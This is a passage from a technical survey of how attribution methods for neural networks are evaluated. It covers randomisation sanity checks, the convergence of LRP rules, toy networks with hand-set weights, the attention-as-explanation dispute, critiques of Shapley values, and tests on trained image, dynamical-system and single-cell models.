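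Multiplying by the input explains the difference. If two pixels have values 10 and 1, and each gets a random weight from a normal distribution centred on zero, the brighter pixel gets the larger score in absolute terms about 94% of the time, but each score is equally likely to be positive or negative. A black pixel with value zero always scores zero. Two unrelated networks can therefore produce maps with the same outline, and whether gradient times input passes the test depends on whether the tester keeps the signs.

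The test doesn't prove that a method is wrong about the trained network. If a trained network and a random one get the same scores for an image but have different leave-one-out values, the method must be wrong about at least one of them, but it could be the random one, which nobody will use. The result is still damaging because scores unaffected by the weights can depend only on the image and the architecture. Such scores could be right about the trained network only by coincidence, or because the image and the architecture already determine the answer. Adebayo and colleagues allow for the second possibility, but they also show that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces maps strikingly like those of some attribution methods.

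### Noise and surviving features

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped to invent LRP, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They ran a perturbation test on three trained classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in this test, but the order was reversed in the randomisation test.

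One cause is the way the test measures similarity. It often uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps. For two maps $A$ and $B$, it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the covariance cannot be negative, the factor is smallest when the covariance is zero, as it is for unrelated noise. Binder and colleagues prove this and show that rank correlation has the same weakness.

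Even a useless method can do very well in this test. One such method ignores the network and returns the input image plus fresh random noise. If the image has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 9, two maps of the same image have variances of 10 and a covariance of 1, so the factor is about 2/20, or 0.1. Without the noise, the factor would be 1, the worst possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so the test can favour gradient methods for the wrong reason.

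The other cause is that randomising the later layers leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers do not respond to a pixel on the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, whatever its weights, so an accurate method should give that pixel a score of zero before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept VGG16 unchanged up to layer 12 and randomised the rest with five different seeds. In the LRP maps, areas such as grass and skin stayed irrelevant, and the outlines of a fish and a golf ball stayed visible.

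Skip connections preserve even more, since they carry activations around the randomised layer. In ResNet-34, which has such connections, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores after a single layer was randomised. A completely different attribution map would therefore have misrepresented a network that had changed only partly.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, with every large one at least $K$ times every small one. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's total exceeds it is at most

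$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

With groups of equal size and $K = 10$, the probability is about 3%. With nine small activations for every large one and $K = 3$, it is 25%, the same as for two equal groups of equally strong activations. So the result is strong only when the large activations are large enough to outweigh the greater number of small ones. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of three trained networks and found them low. However, their theorem covers one neuron, and they use example maps to support extending it to whole networks.

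These arguments explain why an accurate map might change only partly, but they don't justify a map that never changes. Binder and colleagues accept this and recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. In the published version, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) also warn that developers who tune a method's settings while watching its randomisation score may end up selecting for noise.

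Even a pass-or-fail version of the test needs a control, because the image-plus-noise method would pass it. Running that method twice on the unchanged network shows the problem, since the similarity is again 0.1. Gradients need a different control because they are identical on every run with the same image, so one would have to change the image slightly between runs.

### Revised versions of the test

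The choice of images can also affect the result. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the original experiments did not separate a method's sensitivity to the model from the effect of the task. For example, in an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing any network could respond to, so accurate maps for two networks with very different weights might both highlight it.

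Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, building on their proposals in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). They recommend randomising from the input side upwards, which destroys the early features that otherwise survive. They also keep the signs of the scores and avoid rescaling each map by its largest and smallest values, since a single extreme pixel can greatly change either value.

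Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing networks. This would catch the image-plus-noise method, because averaging cuts the variance of the fresh noise from 9 to 0.18, which raises the correlation between the two maps from 0.1 to about 0.85.

The effect was smaller on real methods. For gradient methods, the maps from before and after randomisation became more similar to each other, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If 50 copies remove most of the noise, noise accounts for only about a tenth of the difference that made some methods look much worse than others.

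Efficient MPRT abandons pairwise comparison. It sorts the scores in each map into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative increase after complete randomisation:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random network}) - \xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})}.$$

The reasoning is that a random network contains less information, so an accurate map of it should look more disordered. The image-plus-noise method gets a result near zero, as it should. But a histogram ignores where the scores are, so the result is also zero if randomisation changes a map from (3, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 3), even though every score has moved. In tests of ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset, no method was consistently best, and none produced maps as disordered as random scores, even when the network was completely random.

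### Multiplying positive matrices

The argument from depth concerns the LRP rule that counts only positive contributions. If input $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, its share is

$$Z^+_{ij} = \frac{\max(z_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(z_{kj}, 0)}.$$

These shares form a matrix with no negative entries. Going back through the whole network means multiplying together one such matrix per layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this product approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction.

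The matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

shows how quickly this can happen. Its square has the columns (5, 4) and (4, 5), and its cube has (14, 13) and (13, 14). Dividing $M$ by 3 makes each column add up to 1, so it conserves relevance. Each column then gives the scores of two inputs for one of two outputs.

| Layers | Scores for output 1 | Scores for output 2 | Cosine similarity |
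|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.444, 0.556 | 0.976 |
| 3 | 0.519, 0.481 | 0.481, 0.519 | 0.997 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. Each layer shrinks the difference between the two maps by two thirds. After ten layers, the first input's scores for the two outputs differ by less than 0.00002. The choice of output therefore hardly affects the map, and any change to the weights of a layer added on top would hardly affect it either.

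The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces them with weighted sums of the old columns, which lie inside that cone, so the cone narrows. The proof requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. The identity matrix violates the last condition, and repeatedly multiplying it by itself leaves its columns unchanged. Skip connections add something like an identity matrix at every step, which slows convergence. If half the relevance in the example passed through a skip connection at each layer, the two scores would still differ by 0.017 after ten layers.

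A network whose weights are the entries of $M/3$ mixes its inputs until both outputs are close to their average, and leave-one-out gives exactly the scores in the table. This example therefore does not show that the scores are wrong. A counterexample needs negative weights, which affect the output but not the shares.

Three neurons per layer are enough. Arrange them in a ring, and let each compute twice the corresponding neuron in the layer below, plus the next one round the ring, minus twice the one after that. If all the inputs are 1, every neuron in every layer outputs 1. After two layers, the first output near this input is

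$$0\,x_1 + 8\,x_2 - 7\,x_3.$$

The positive-only rule gives the inputs shares of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11, so an input with no local effect gets a large share and one that strongly lowers the output gets a positive share. After ten layers, the scores for every output are 0.335, 0.331 and 0.335 in some order, although the three outputs still respond very differently to the inputs.

### Convergence in trained networks

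A theorem about infinitely many layers does not strictly apply to a network with 16, so Sixt and colleagues measured convergence on VGG16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network, using 200 images for each. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, passed both back towards the input, and computed the cosine similarity of the results. For the positive-only rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network.

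They also compared explanations of different classes on the same image. On VGG16, they used the positive-only rule to explain the scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After rescaling, the two maps were almost identical, and the reported L1 norm of their absolute differences was 0.000371. Across the images, the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was close to 1 for methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

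This comparison avoids the gap in the randomisation test because both maps describe the same trained network. If the two class scores depend on the pixels differently, at least one map is wrong about a network that people use. The noise objection is also much weaker here, since noise can make two maps look less alike but cannot explain an SSIM close to 1. Binder and colleagues complain that the randomisation test seems unrelated to any use of a well-trained model, but explaining why a classifier scored one class above another is an ordinary use.

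The measurements also show which rules escape.

| Rule | Result on trained networks |
|---|---|
| Positive-only LRP | Converges fastest, along with two other methods |
| LRP with positive and negative shares weighted 2 and 1 | Converges |
| LRP with positive and negative shares weighted 5 and 4 | Converges less on VGG16, considerably on ResNet-50; noisy maps |
| Epsilon rule | Does not converge |
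| DeepLIFT | Does not converge |

The epsilon rule avoids convergence because it keeps negative contributions at full strength. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

The ring of three neurons is misleading about the rule in the second row, which subtracts the negative shares after doubling the positive ones. On the ring, the maps for two outputs have a cosine similarity of −0.34 after one layer and −0.46 after two, so they show no sign of converging. On the trained networks, the similarity reached at least 0.99, so using the ring to defend this rule would have led to the wrong conclusion about VGG16.

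Practitioners often use the epsilon rule in the last dense layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG16, this combination made the maps respond to randomisation, but mostly in the brightness of whole regions. The later layers could not change which details stood out within a region. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the combination did not prevent convergence across the whole image.

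The results do not automatically carry over to LRP for Transformers, which Sixt and colleagues did not test. CP-LRP and AttnLRP normally use the epsilon rule in linear layers, so their matrices contain negative entries and the theorem does not apply. The gamma rule, which Achtibat and colleagues preferred for images, comes closer to positive-only sharing as its extra weight grows, but we would need to measure whether it converges at the settings people use.

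Class-insensitive maps can still do well in perturbation tests, which may explain part of the disagreement that Binder and colleagues found. Sixt and colleagues point out that the usual image collections show one object per picture, so a map that highlights the object regardless of class will select pixels that matter to the correct class. They accept that such a map may be enough for some purposes, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local details are predictive and the scan contains no competing object.

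### The derivation behind positive-only sharing

Deep Taylor decomposition is the theory that supplies the usual justification for the positive-only rule. Sixt and colleagues recommended revisiting its derivation in light of their theorem. The weakness is visible on a single neuron. The theory picks a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input at which the neuron's output is zero, and scores each input by its weight times its distance from the root:

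$$a_i = w_i\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

A neuron that computes $x_1 - x_2$ outputs 2 at the input (3, 1). Every point $(r, r)$ is a root, and it gives the scores $3 - r$ and $r - 1$.

| Root | Scores | Corresponding rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3, −1 | Epsilon rule |
| (1, 1) | 2, 0 | Positive-only rule |
| (2, 2) | 1, 1 | Sharing by squared weights |

The scores always add up to 2, and a suitable $r$ can produce any split of that total. Requiring non-negative scores still allows any $r$ from 1 to 3. The expansion therefore does not justify the positive-only rule unless there is an independent reason to choose its root.

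Depth adds a further problem when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are themselves hidden neurons. The positive-only rule sets $r$ equal to $x_2$, so the relevance of the first neuron is $x_1 - x_2$, which depends on both neurons. At the next layer down, the derivation treats this relevance as $x_1$ times a constant (here ⅔) and divides it among the inputs of the first neuron alone. An input that feeds only the second neuron gets no relevance, although raising it could lower the output. The approximation that lets the theory proceed layer by layer therefore discards negative evidence, and the absence of that evidence causes convergence.

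### Maps as a record of the information used

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) defend these methods in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that maps from guided backpropagation, positive-only LRP and deep Taylor decomposition show which information in the input the network uses, and that it is a mistake to treat the values as scores for individual pixels.

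The argument starts from a network with one hidden layer and random weights. A hidden neuron is active only if its weight vector lies on the same side as the input. The ordinary gradient adds some of these vectors and subtracts others, so their shared direction tends to cancel. A method that filters out the negative terms only adds vectors on the input's side. With enough neurons, and weights equally likely to point in any direction, the sum points along the input, so the map is a copy of the image.

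Eight neurons in two dimensions illustrate this. Their weight vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, and the four active ones lie at 22.5° and 67.5° on either side of the input. If an output adds the neurons at 22.5° and −67.5° and subtracts the other two active neurons, its gradient is perpendicular to the input. Guided backpropagation keeps only the two added vectors, whose sum has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the input.

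For deeper networks, Zheng and colleagues prove that better alignment at one layer improves alignment at the layer below if the weight vectors are orthogonal and equal in length. The weights of a random VGG16 nearly met these conditions, and its maps closely resembled the image. The trained network's weights met them less well, and its maps resembled the image less, keeping the edges of a bird but losing the leaves and branches around it. So the maps partly depend on learned weights, even though randomising the last layers hardly changes them.

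Two experiments challenge the earlier explanations. In one, Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in some layers to zero instead of randomising them, and the maps changed markedly. They take this as evidence against the rank-one account. The result refutes the claim that no change to later layers can matter. But setting so many weights to zero can create the zero or orthogonal columns that the theorem excludes, so the result does not disprove the theorem.

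In the other experiment, they passed back only the strongest 10% of activations at a layer, and then only the weakest 10% of the nonzero ones. The two maps differed when backpropagation started from an early layer, but not when it started from a late one. This counts against the idea that large activations keep the maps stable. The rank-one theorem also predicts this result for positive-only LRP, since almost any starting vector ends up pointing in the same direction. The alignment account adds more for guided backpropagation, whose matrices contain negative entries and so fall outside the theorem.

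Zheng and colleagues tested whether guided backpropagation maps contain enough information for a decision by feeding them, as if they were images, back into a ResNet-18 classifier with 92.47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The classifier's decision stayed much the same for some images and changed substantially for others. It made more errors on the images for which its decision changed substantially. This suggests that the maps carry information relevant to how reliably the network classifies an image.

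But a network can use information that isn't evidence for the class being explained. If we add a second output to the eight-neuron example, with all the signs reversed, the gradients of the two outputs are exact opposites, so any small change that raises one lowers the other. Their guided backpropagation maps still have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and with many more neurons both would approach the same copy of the input. Such a map could help a developer check whether a classifier discards information about the background, but it could not show which parts of the image favour "cat" over "dog".

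## Deciding whether a simplified case supports a general claim

A network with hand-set weights can prove that an attribution method sometimes fails, but people use attribution scores on trained models. Researchers disagree about how much those users can learn from such a proof. In "AttributionLab", Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that is unfaithful in a controlled setting will be unreliable in more complex ones. Three years earlier, Jacovi and Goldberg considered such proofs unproductive and called on researchers to measure how faithful a method is instead.

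### What a designer gains by setting the weights

The colour-counting network in "AttributionLab" shows the advantages of a controlled setting. Its basic unit recognises one whole number $N$:

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big), \qquad I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}$ is 1 if $x$ exceeds $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N$ is 1 only when $x = N$. To detect a colour, the network adds three such units, one each for red, green and blue, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matches, so every coloured pixel affects the output equally, and a correct map must give them all equal scores.

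Zhang and colleagues compare each map with this known answer. Precision is the share of the total absolute score that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the average absolute score on the relevant pixels, after rescaling the map to lie between −1 and 1. A method passes if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is at least 0.5.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP | Passes if signs are ignored, fails if they count |
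| LIME | Passes or fails depending on how the image is divided into regions |
| Integrated gradients | Passes with the true background colour as baseline, fails with black |
| Occlusion (leave-one-out on parts of the image) | Same as integrated gradients |
| Grad-CAM and two methods that use masks | Pass when only positive evidence counts |

These results show why methods fail as well as that they fail. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was (20, 20, 20), the network's background colour. On a trained network, nobody would have known which baseline was right.

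The verdicts also depend on the scoring formula. Suppose an image has 100 relevant pixels and 100 irrelevant ones. A map that gives all 200 the same score has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it passes with an F1 of 0.67. A second map gives the irrelevant pixels a score of 0, 99 of the relevant pixels a score of 1, and the last relevant pixel a score of 10. It fails with an F1 of 0.20. The score of 10 is an error, but most users would still prefer the second map. The threshold matters too. With one way of dividing the image, LIME passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.6.

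If a method fails this test, that disproves the claim that it is faithful on every network of this kind. Concluding that it will probably fail on trained networks too requires assuming that the controlled network is an easy case for the method. The network may be hard for an attribution method even though a reader can easily understand it.

For an orange pixel, (255, 127, 0), with the background colour as the baseline, the detector outputs 0 along the straight path from baseline to pixel until the last 1/362 of the way, where it climbs to 1. Calculated exactly, integrated gradients assigns 0.649 to red, 0.296 to green and 0.055 to blue. But software approximates the integral by sampling the slope at a limited number of points. With 100 equal steps, sampled at their midpoints, every sampled slope is zero, so the pixel gets no credit. With 200 steps, one sample falls on the climb, and the scores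 add up to 1.81 instead of 1.

The plain gradient has a different problem because every matching pixel is exactly on a ReLU corner, where the slope is 1 on one side and −1 on the other. A trained classifier is unlikely to have a spike like this in its response to a single shade out of 256, so a failure caused by these spikes would be weak evidence about trained classifiers. Zhang and colleagues chose a conventional architecture to keep their network realistic, but acknowledge that it still does not fully resemble a trained one.

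### Whether every method must fail

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail in some cases because, by the pigeonhole principle, an explanation that contains less information than the model must sometimes deviate from it.

Two models can share a score without either score being wrong, even though a short list of scores can't distinguish every model from every other. The straight line $A$ and the peaked function $P$ share a score of 2, which is the correct rise from the baseline for both and misleads only a user who reads it as the slope. Similarly, leave-one-out always gives the exact effect of removing one input, on any network. Failure is inevitable only under criteria that require more information than a list of scores can hold, such as a full account of the model's reasoning.

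Their practical advice does not depend on this argument. They want a definition that lets researchers call a method "sufficiently faithful" to be useful, and they suggest two ways to grade fidelity. One is by model and task, since a method might work for film reviews but not for question answering. The other is by region of the input space, so that a user could trust the scores for some inputs even if the method fails on others. They leave the formula as an open challenge.

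A simple version needs a reference $r(x)$ for the correct scores, a distance $d$, a tolerance $t$ and a distribution $D$ of the inputs that users will meet. The failure rate of the scores $a(x)$ is then

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\, d(a(x),\, r(x)) > t \,\big].$$

Average error is a poor substitute for the failure rate. If one method is off by 0.1 on every input, and another is exact on 99% of inputs and off by 10 on the rest, both have an average error of 0.1. With a tolerance of 1, the first method never fails and the second fails on 1% of inputs. A developer looking for broad patterns might prefer the second method, but a loan applicant in that 1% would get a badly wrong explanation.

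Counterexamples are still useful alongside grading because they show where to look for faults. For example, analyzing a one-input neuron revealed when leaving the constant out of LRP's denominator flips a score's sign. A researcher can extend that condition to several inputs and use it to decide which neurons to count in a trained network. Averaging the errors over randomly sampled inputs would have been slower and might have missed the fault.

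### The dispute over attention weights

Language model researchers had a similar argument about attention weights. These weights set each token's share in a head's average, so they look like ready-made attribution scores, and some researchers considered them inherently interpretable. Jain and Wallace disagreed in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

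Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to different assumptions about fidelity. Jain and Wallace tried to find different attention weights that gave similar decisions on the same input. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on comparing whole models. They trained models adversarially to mimic the original model's decisions while producing different attention weights.

Suppose an attention head gives two tokens weights of ¾ and ¼, and both tokens have a value of 5. The output is 5, and it stays at 5 if we swap the weights. So on this input, the output does not determine the attention map.

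But a head computes its attention weights from queries and keys, so nobody can swap those weights on one input alone without altering the mechanism. If the logits are $\ln 3$ and 0, reversing the sign of the key weights swaps the attention weights. It also swaps them when the values are 4 and 8, which changes the output from 5 to 7, so the altered head is a different model. The swap leaves every output unchanged only if the two values are always equal, as in the zero-weight example about positional encoding, and then attention has no influence on the output.

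A counterexample on one input does not show whether a complete model could attend differently and behave the same. Adversarial training can show this because it produces a full set of weights. However, it rewards unusual attention, so it does not show that ordinary training would produce such a model. Jacovi and Goldberg report that Wiegreffe and Pinter also found cases where attention carried useful information about the model.

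Attention weights do not depend on which output the user wants to explain, and no retraining would remove this limitation. If the same small head has a second output that is the negative of the first, both outputs get the same map, although everything that raises one lowers the other.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* reports a perturbation test of attribution methods on three trained Transformers, including attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. Rollout scored 0.017 and −0.002 on two of the models, about the same as random scores. On the third it scored 0.885, compared with −0.008 for random scores and 5.140 for the best method. The claims "attention is explanation" and "attention is not explanation" are both too broad to describe these results.

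### Counting failures over every small function

Most toy proofs use one or two networks. To test the Shapley scores that SHAP approximates, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) instead checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on/off inputs, at each of the 16 possible input settings.

Their criterion comes from logic. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of input values that guarantees the output, and irrelevant otherwise. An earlier paper in the series, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), set out the requirement that irrelevant features have no importance.

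Their main example outputs 1 when $x_1$ is 0 and exactly one of the other three inputs is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0. Fixing the other three inputs at 0 guarantees that output whatever the value of $x_1$, so $x_1$ is irrelevant. Yet $x_1$ has the largest Shapley score, 0.172, while the relevant features get −0.120 each.

The enumeration shows how common such faults are, and how much the answer depends on what one counts.

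| Fault | Functions with the fault at some input | Share of all function-input pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.16% |

A critic and a defender could use the same data to quote different rates for the second fault, 61.7% and 10.0% respectively. A user who wants to explain one prediction needs the rate over inputs. But even that rate gives every truth table equal weight, and training does not produce them at random.

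The 99.7% in the first row needs a different explanation, since almost every function has the fault. Consider a model that approves a loan only if income and credit history are both good, and an applicant with bad income and good history. The bad income guarantees refusal, so the history is irrelevant. With all four combinations equally likely, the Shapley scores are −0.375 for income and 0.125 for history. History gets 0.125 because a good history raises the average approval rate from ¼ to ½, which is true of the model but doesn't help guarantee this refusal. The first row therefore mostly reflects that Shapley scores and logical relevance measure different things. The last row is harder to excuse, because a user who reads only the top feature would learn nothing about what guarantees the output.

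Larger functions can have these faults too. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions that have them for any number of inputs from three or four upwards. This is an existence proof, so it does not show how often the faults occur in larger functions.

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) responded to the objection that their earlier examples were too simple. They checked two published decision trees for inputs where an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. They found such inputs in 151 of 768 possible cases for a medical diagnosis tree and 82 of 486 for a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. For one patient without petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin), the absence of petechiae was irrelevant but scored −0.143, while vomiting was relevant and scored 0.045. On decision diagrams built from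 five public datasets, the share of tested cases where an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

These rates are close to or above the 10% in the enumeration, so the fault isn't confined to artificial functions. But they aren't rates among actual patients, because the 768 inputs are all the possible combinations of symptoms, including any that never occur together. The Shapley calculation also treats all combinations as equally likely. Weighting them by how often they occur could raise or lower the rates. Decision trees are also very different from neural networks.

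Huang and Marques-Silva also support their relevance criterion by arguing that an irrelevant feature never appears in a minimal adversarial example, meaning a smallest set of changes that alters the prediction. This helps explain why relevance matters. But they also prove that a feature appears in some minimal adversarial example exactly when it is relevant. The two criteria therefore always agree, so adversarial examples cannot independently confirm the relevance criterion.

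### Carrying a toy result over to trained models

The first step is to name the mechanism that causes the fault. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) separates Shapley attributions into two parts. A value function assigns a number to each group of known features, and a sharing rule divides the total among the features. The Shapley axioms justify only the sharing rule.

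We can test whether the Shapley rule or the value function causes the fault in the four-input example by keeping the rule and replacing the value function. Let a group of features be worth 1 if its values guarantee the output, and 0 if they do not. Only groups that contain all of the last three inputs are worth 1, so the Shapley rule gives those inputs ⅓ each and $x_1$ zero. The fault disappears, which suggests that it came from the original value function, an average over random inputs.

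*The Explanation Game* (2025) takes a similar approach, keeping Shapley values but redefining the score to avoid the faults found in 2023. The critics therefore object to a particular way of using Shapley values. But the abstract of *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still presents the use of Shapley values in explainability as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

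Changing one part of a method can remove a fault even if the other part also contributed to it. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a model that outputs $X_1 + X_2$ and does not use $X_3$, which has a correlation of $\rho$ with $X_1$. Shapley shares of the output's variance give $X_3$ a score of $\rho^2/4$, so at $\rho = 0.8$ the three features score 0.34, 0.50 and 0.16. Proportional marginal effects, another sharing rule, uses the same information about groups of features and gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Changing the sharing rule therefore removes the credit given to an unused feature, much as changing the value function did above. Authors who attribute a fault to one part should say which alternatives they compared.

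Next, the author has to predict a symptom observable in a trained model. On the colour-counting network, DeepSHAP gave positive and negative scores to pixels that all had the same effect. Zhang and colleagues then looked at VGG16 and saw scores with opposite signs on neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

The check was visual, with no count or measured rate, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which pixels VGG16 uses. Mixed signs can also be correct. For example, a neuron that detects an edge by subtracting one pixel from the next gives the two pixels opposite effects. A better prediction would be that removing pixels with negative scores often lowers the output, which would rarely happen if the signs were correct.

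The experiment then has to change only the suspected mechanism. "AttributionLab" does this when it examines the complaint that perturbation tests disrupt a network by giving it unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues built their network with and without extra channels that disturb the count whenever an unplanned colour appears. They ranked the attribution methods by three perturbation tests and measured how closely each ranking correlated with the ranking by the known answer.

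| Perturbation test | Without the extra channels | With the extra channels |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (adds pixels in order of score) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (removes pixels in order of score) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (compares summed scores with the effect of removing groups) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar colours made every test worse, and the insertion test's results became almost unrelated to the truth. Insertion was only moderately reliable even without those colours, so unfamiliar inputs are not its only problem.

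Researchers can make the same kind of comparison on a trained model by changing one backward rule and leaving the network unchanged. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) does this on ViT-B/16, an image Transformer. Its method treats attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does. Replacing that rule with ordinary gradients through the attention block lowered a localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624. However, the comparison used settings selected for good localisation, which may have favoured the original rule. Localisation measures whether scores fall where people expect, so the drop is not direct evidence of lower fidelity.

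### Measuring the failure by more than one criterion

To measure how badly scores fail, one needs something to compare them with. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, found a middle way between hand-set weights and a model about which nothing is known. They trained an ordinary network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of convection whose equations are

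$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

The system is chaotic, so a tiny change in the starting state can grow into a large one. The network has three hidden layers and predicts the state 0.25 time units ahead almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.9999. Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could calculate how a small change in the state affects the true future state. They turned this into three references, one for each kind of method: the slope alone, the slope multiplied by the state (for gradient times input and LRP), and the slope averaged along a path from a baseline (for integrated gradients and SHAP).

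The comparison of each method with each reference used four criteria: the sign of the scores, the most important variable, the ranking of all three variables, and the size of the scores. For the attribution methods, two of these criteria made the same mismatch look very different.

| Criterion | Method compared with its own reference | Method compared with another reference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of signs that agree | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.76 |
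| Correlation of the sizes of scores | 0.86 to 0.99, leaving out positive-only LRP | 0.19 to 0.33 |

A method that answers the wrong question is clearly unsuitable when judged by the size of its attributions, but it looks tolerable when judged only by their signs, even though guessing would get about half the signs right. Higgs and colleagues conclude that no criterion is reliable on its own.

These references describe the weather-like system rather than the network, which limits what the comparison shows about fidelity. For example, the plain gradient is by definition the network's slope, so any gap between it and the system's true slope is an error in the network.

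Such errors were unexpectedly largest in the system's calmer regions. For six of the seven methods, scores were closest to their matching references where the system stretches small disturbances much more in one direction than in others, even though forecasts were slightly worse there. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly in calm regions, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still forecast well. A perfectly faithful explanation of such a network would disagree with the equations.

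A researcher has to intervene on the model itself to tell a bad explanation from a bad model. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* does this with simulated cells in which each of 128 genes has 10 regulators. A Transformer learns to predict what happens to the cell when an experimenter alters one gene.

LRP scores for the genes recovered some of the direct links between them, but not whether a link raised or lowered activity. Masking the genes in the model and recording the change in its predictions did not recover the network well either. The model had probably not learned the network, so the poor LRP scores alone do not show that LRP failed.

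The model relied much more on a separate input that specifies which gene the experimenter altered. Removing that input reduced the correlation between predicted and true effects from 0.506 to 0.035. LRP's scores for the input had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the resulting changes in the predictions. This rank correlation is evidence about fidelity because it compares the scores with the model's own behaviour. The comparison with the simulated genes depends on both the quality of the explanation and the quality of the model.

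### Disagreements between toy and trained models

The same researchers tested several methods on each cell-type model before choosing one. They used the same two-way perturbation test as Achtibat and colleagues, in which higher values are better, but masked genes instead of tokens.

| Method | Pythia-based model | Gemma 2-based model | scGPT (blood cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with the CP-LRP attention rule | 1.198 | **1.085** | 4.948 |
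| LRP with the AttnLRP rules | **1.283** | 0.945 | **5.140** |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random scores | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Two methods that do well on toy examples did badly here. Gradient times input came closest to leave-one-out in the small attention head, but did worse than random scores on two of these three trained models. The head has one layer and no LayerNorm, so it could not show what happens when errors build up through a deep Transformer.

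Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance on every network, and it passes the colour-counting test with the right baseline. It nearly matched LRP on the Pythia-based model but scored far below random on scGPT. A poor baseline could explain the low score, since nobody knows the right one for a cell. The test could also explain it, because masking genes may create inputs unlike the model's training data. In either case, a good result on one architecture did not guarantee a good result on another.

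The ring of three neurons, which wrongly suggested that one LRP rule would not converge on VGG16, gave false reassurance of the same kind.

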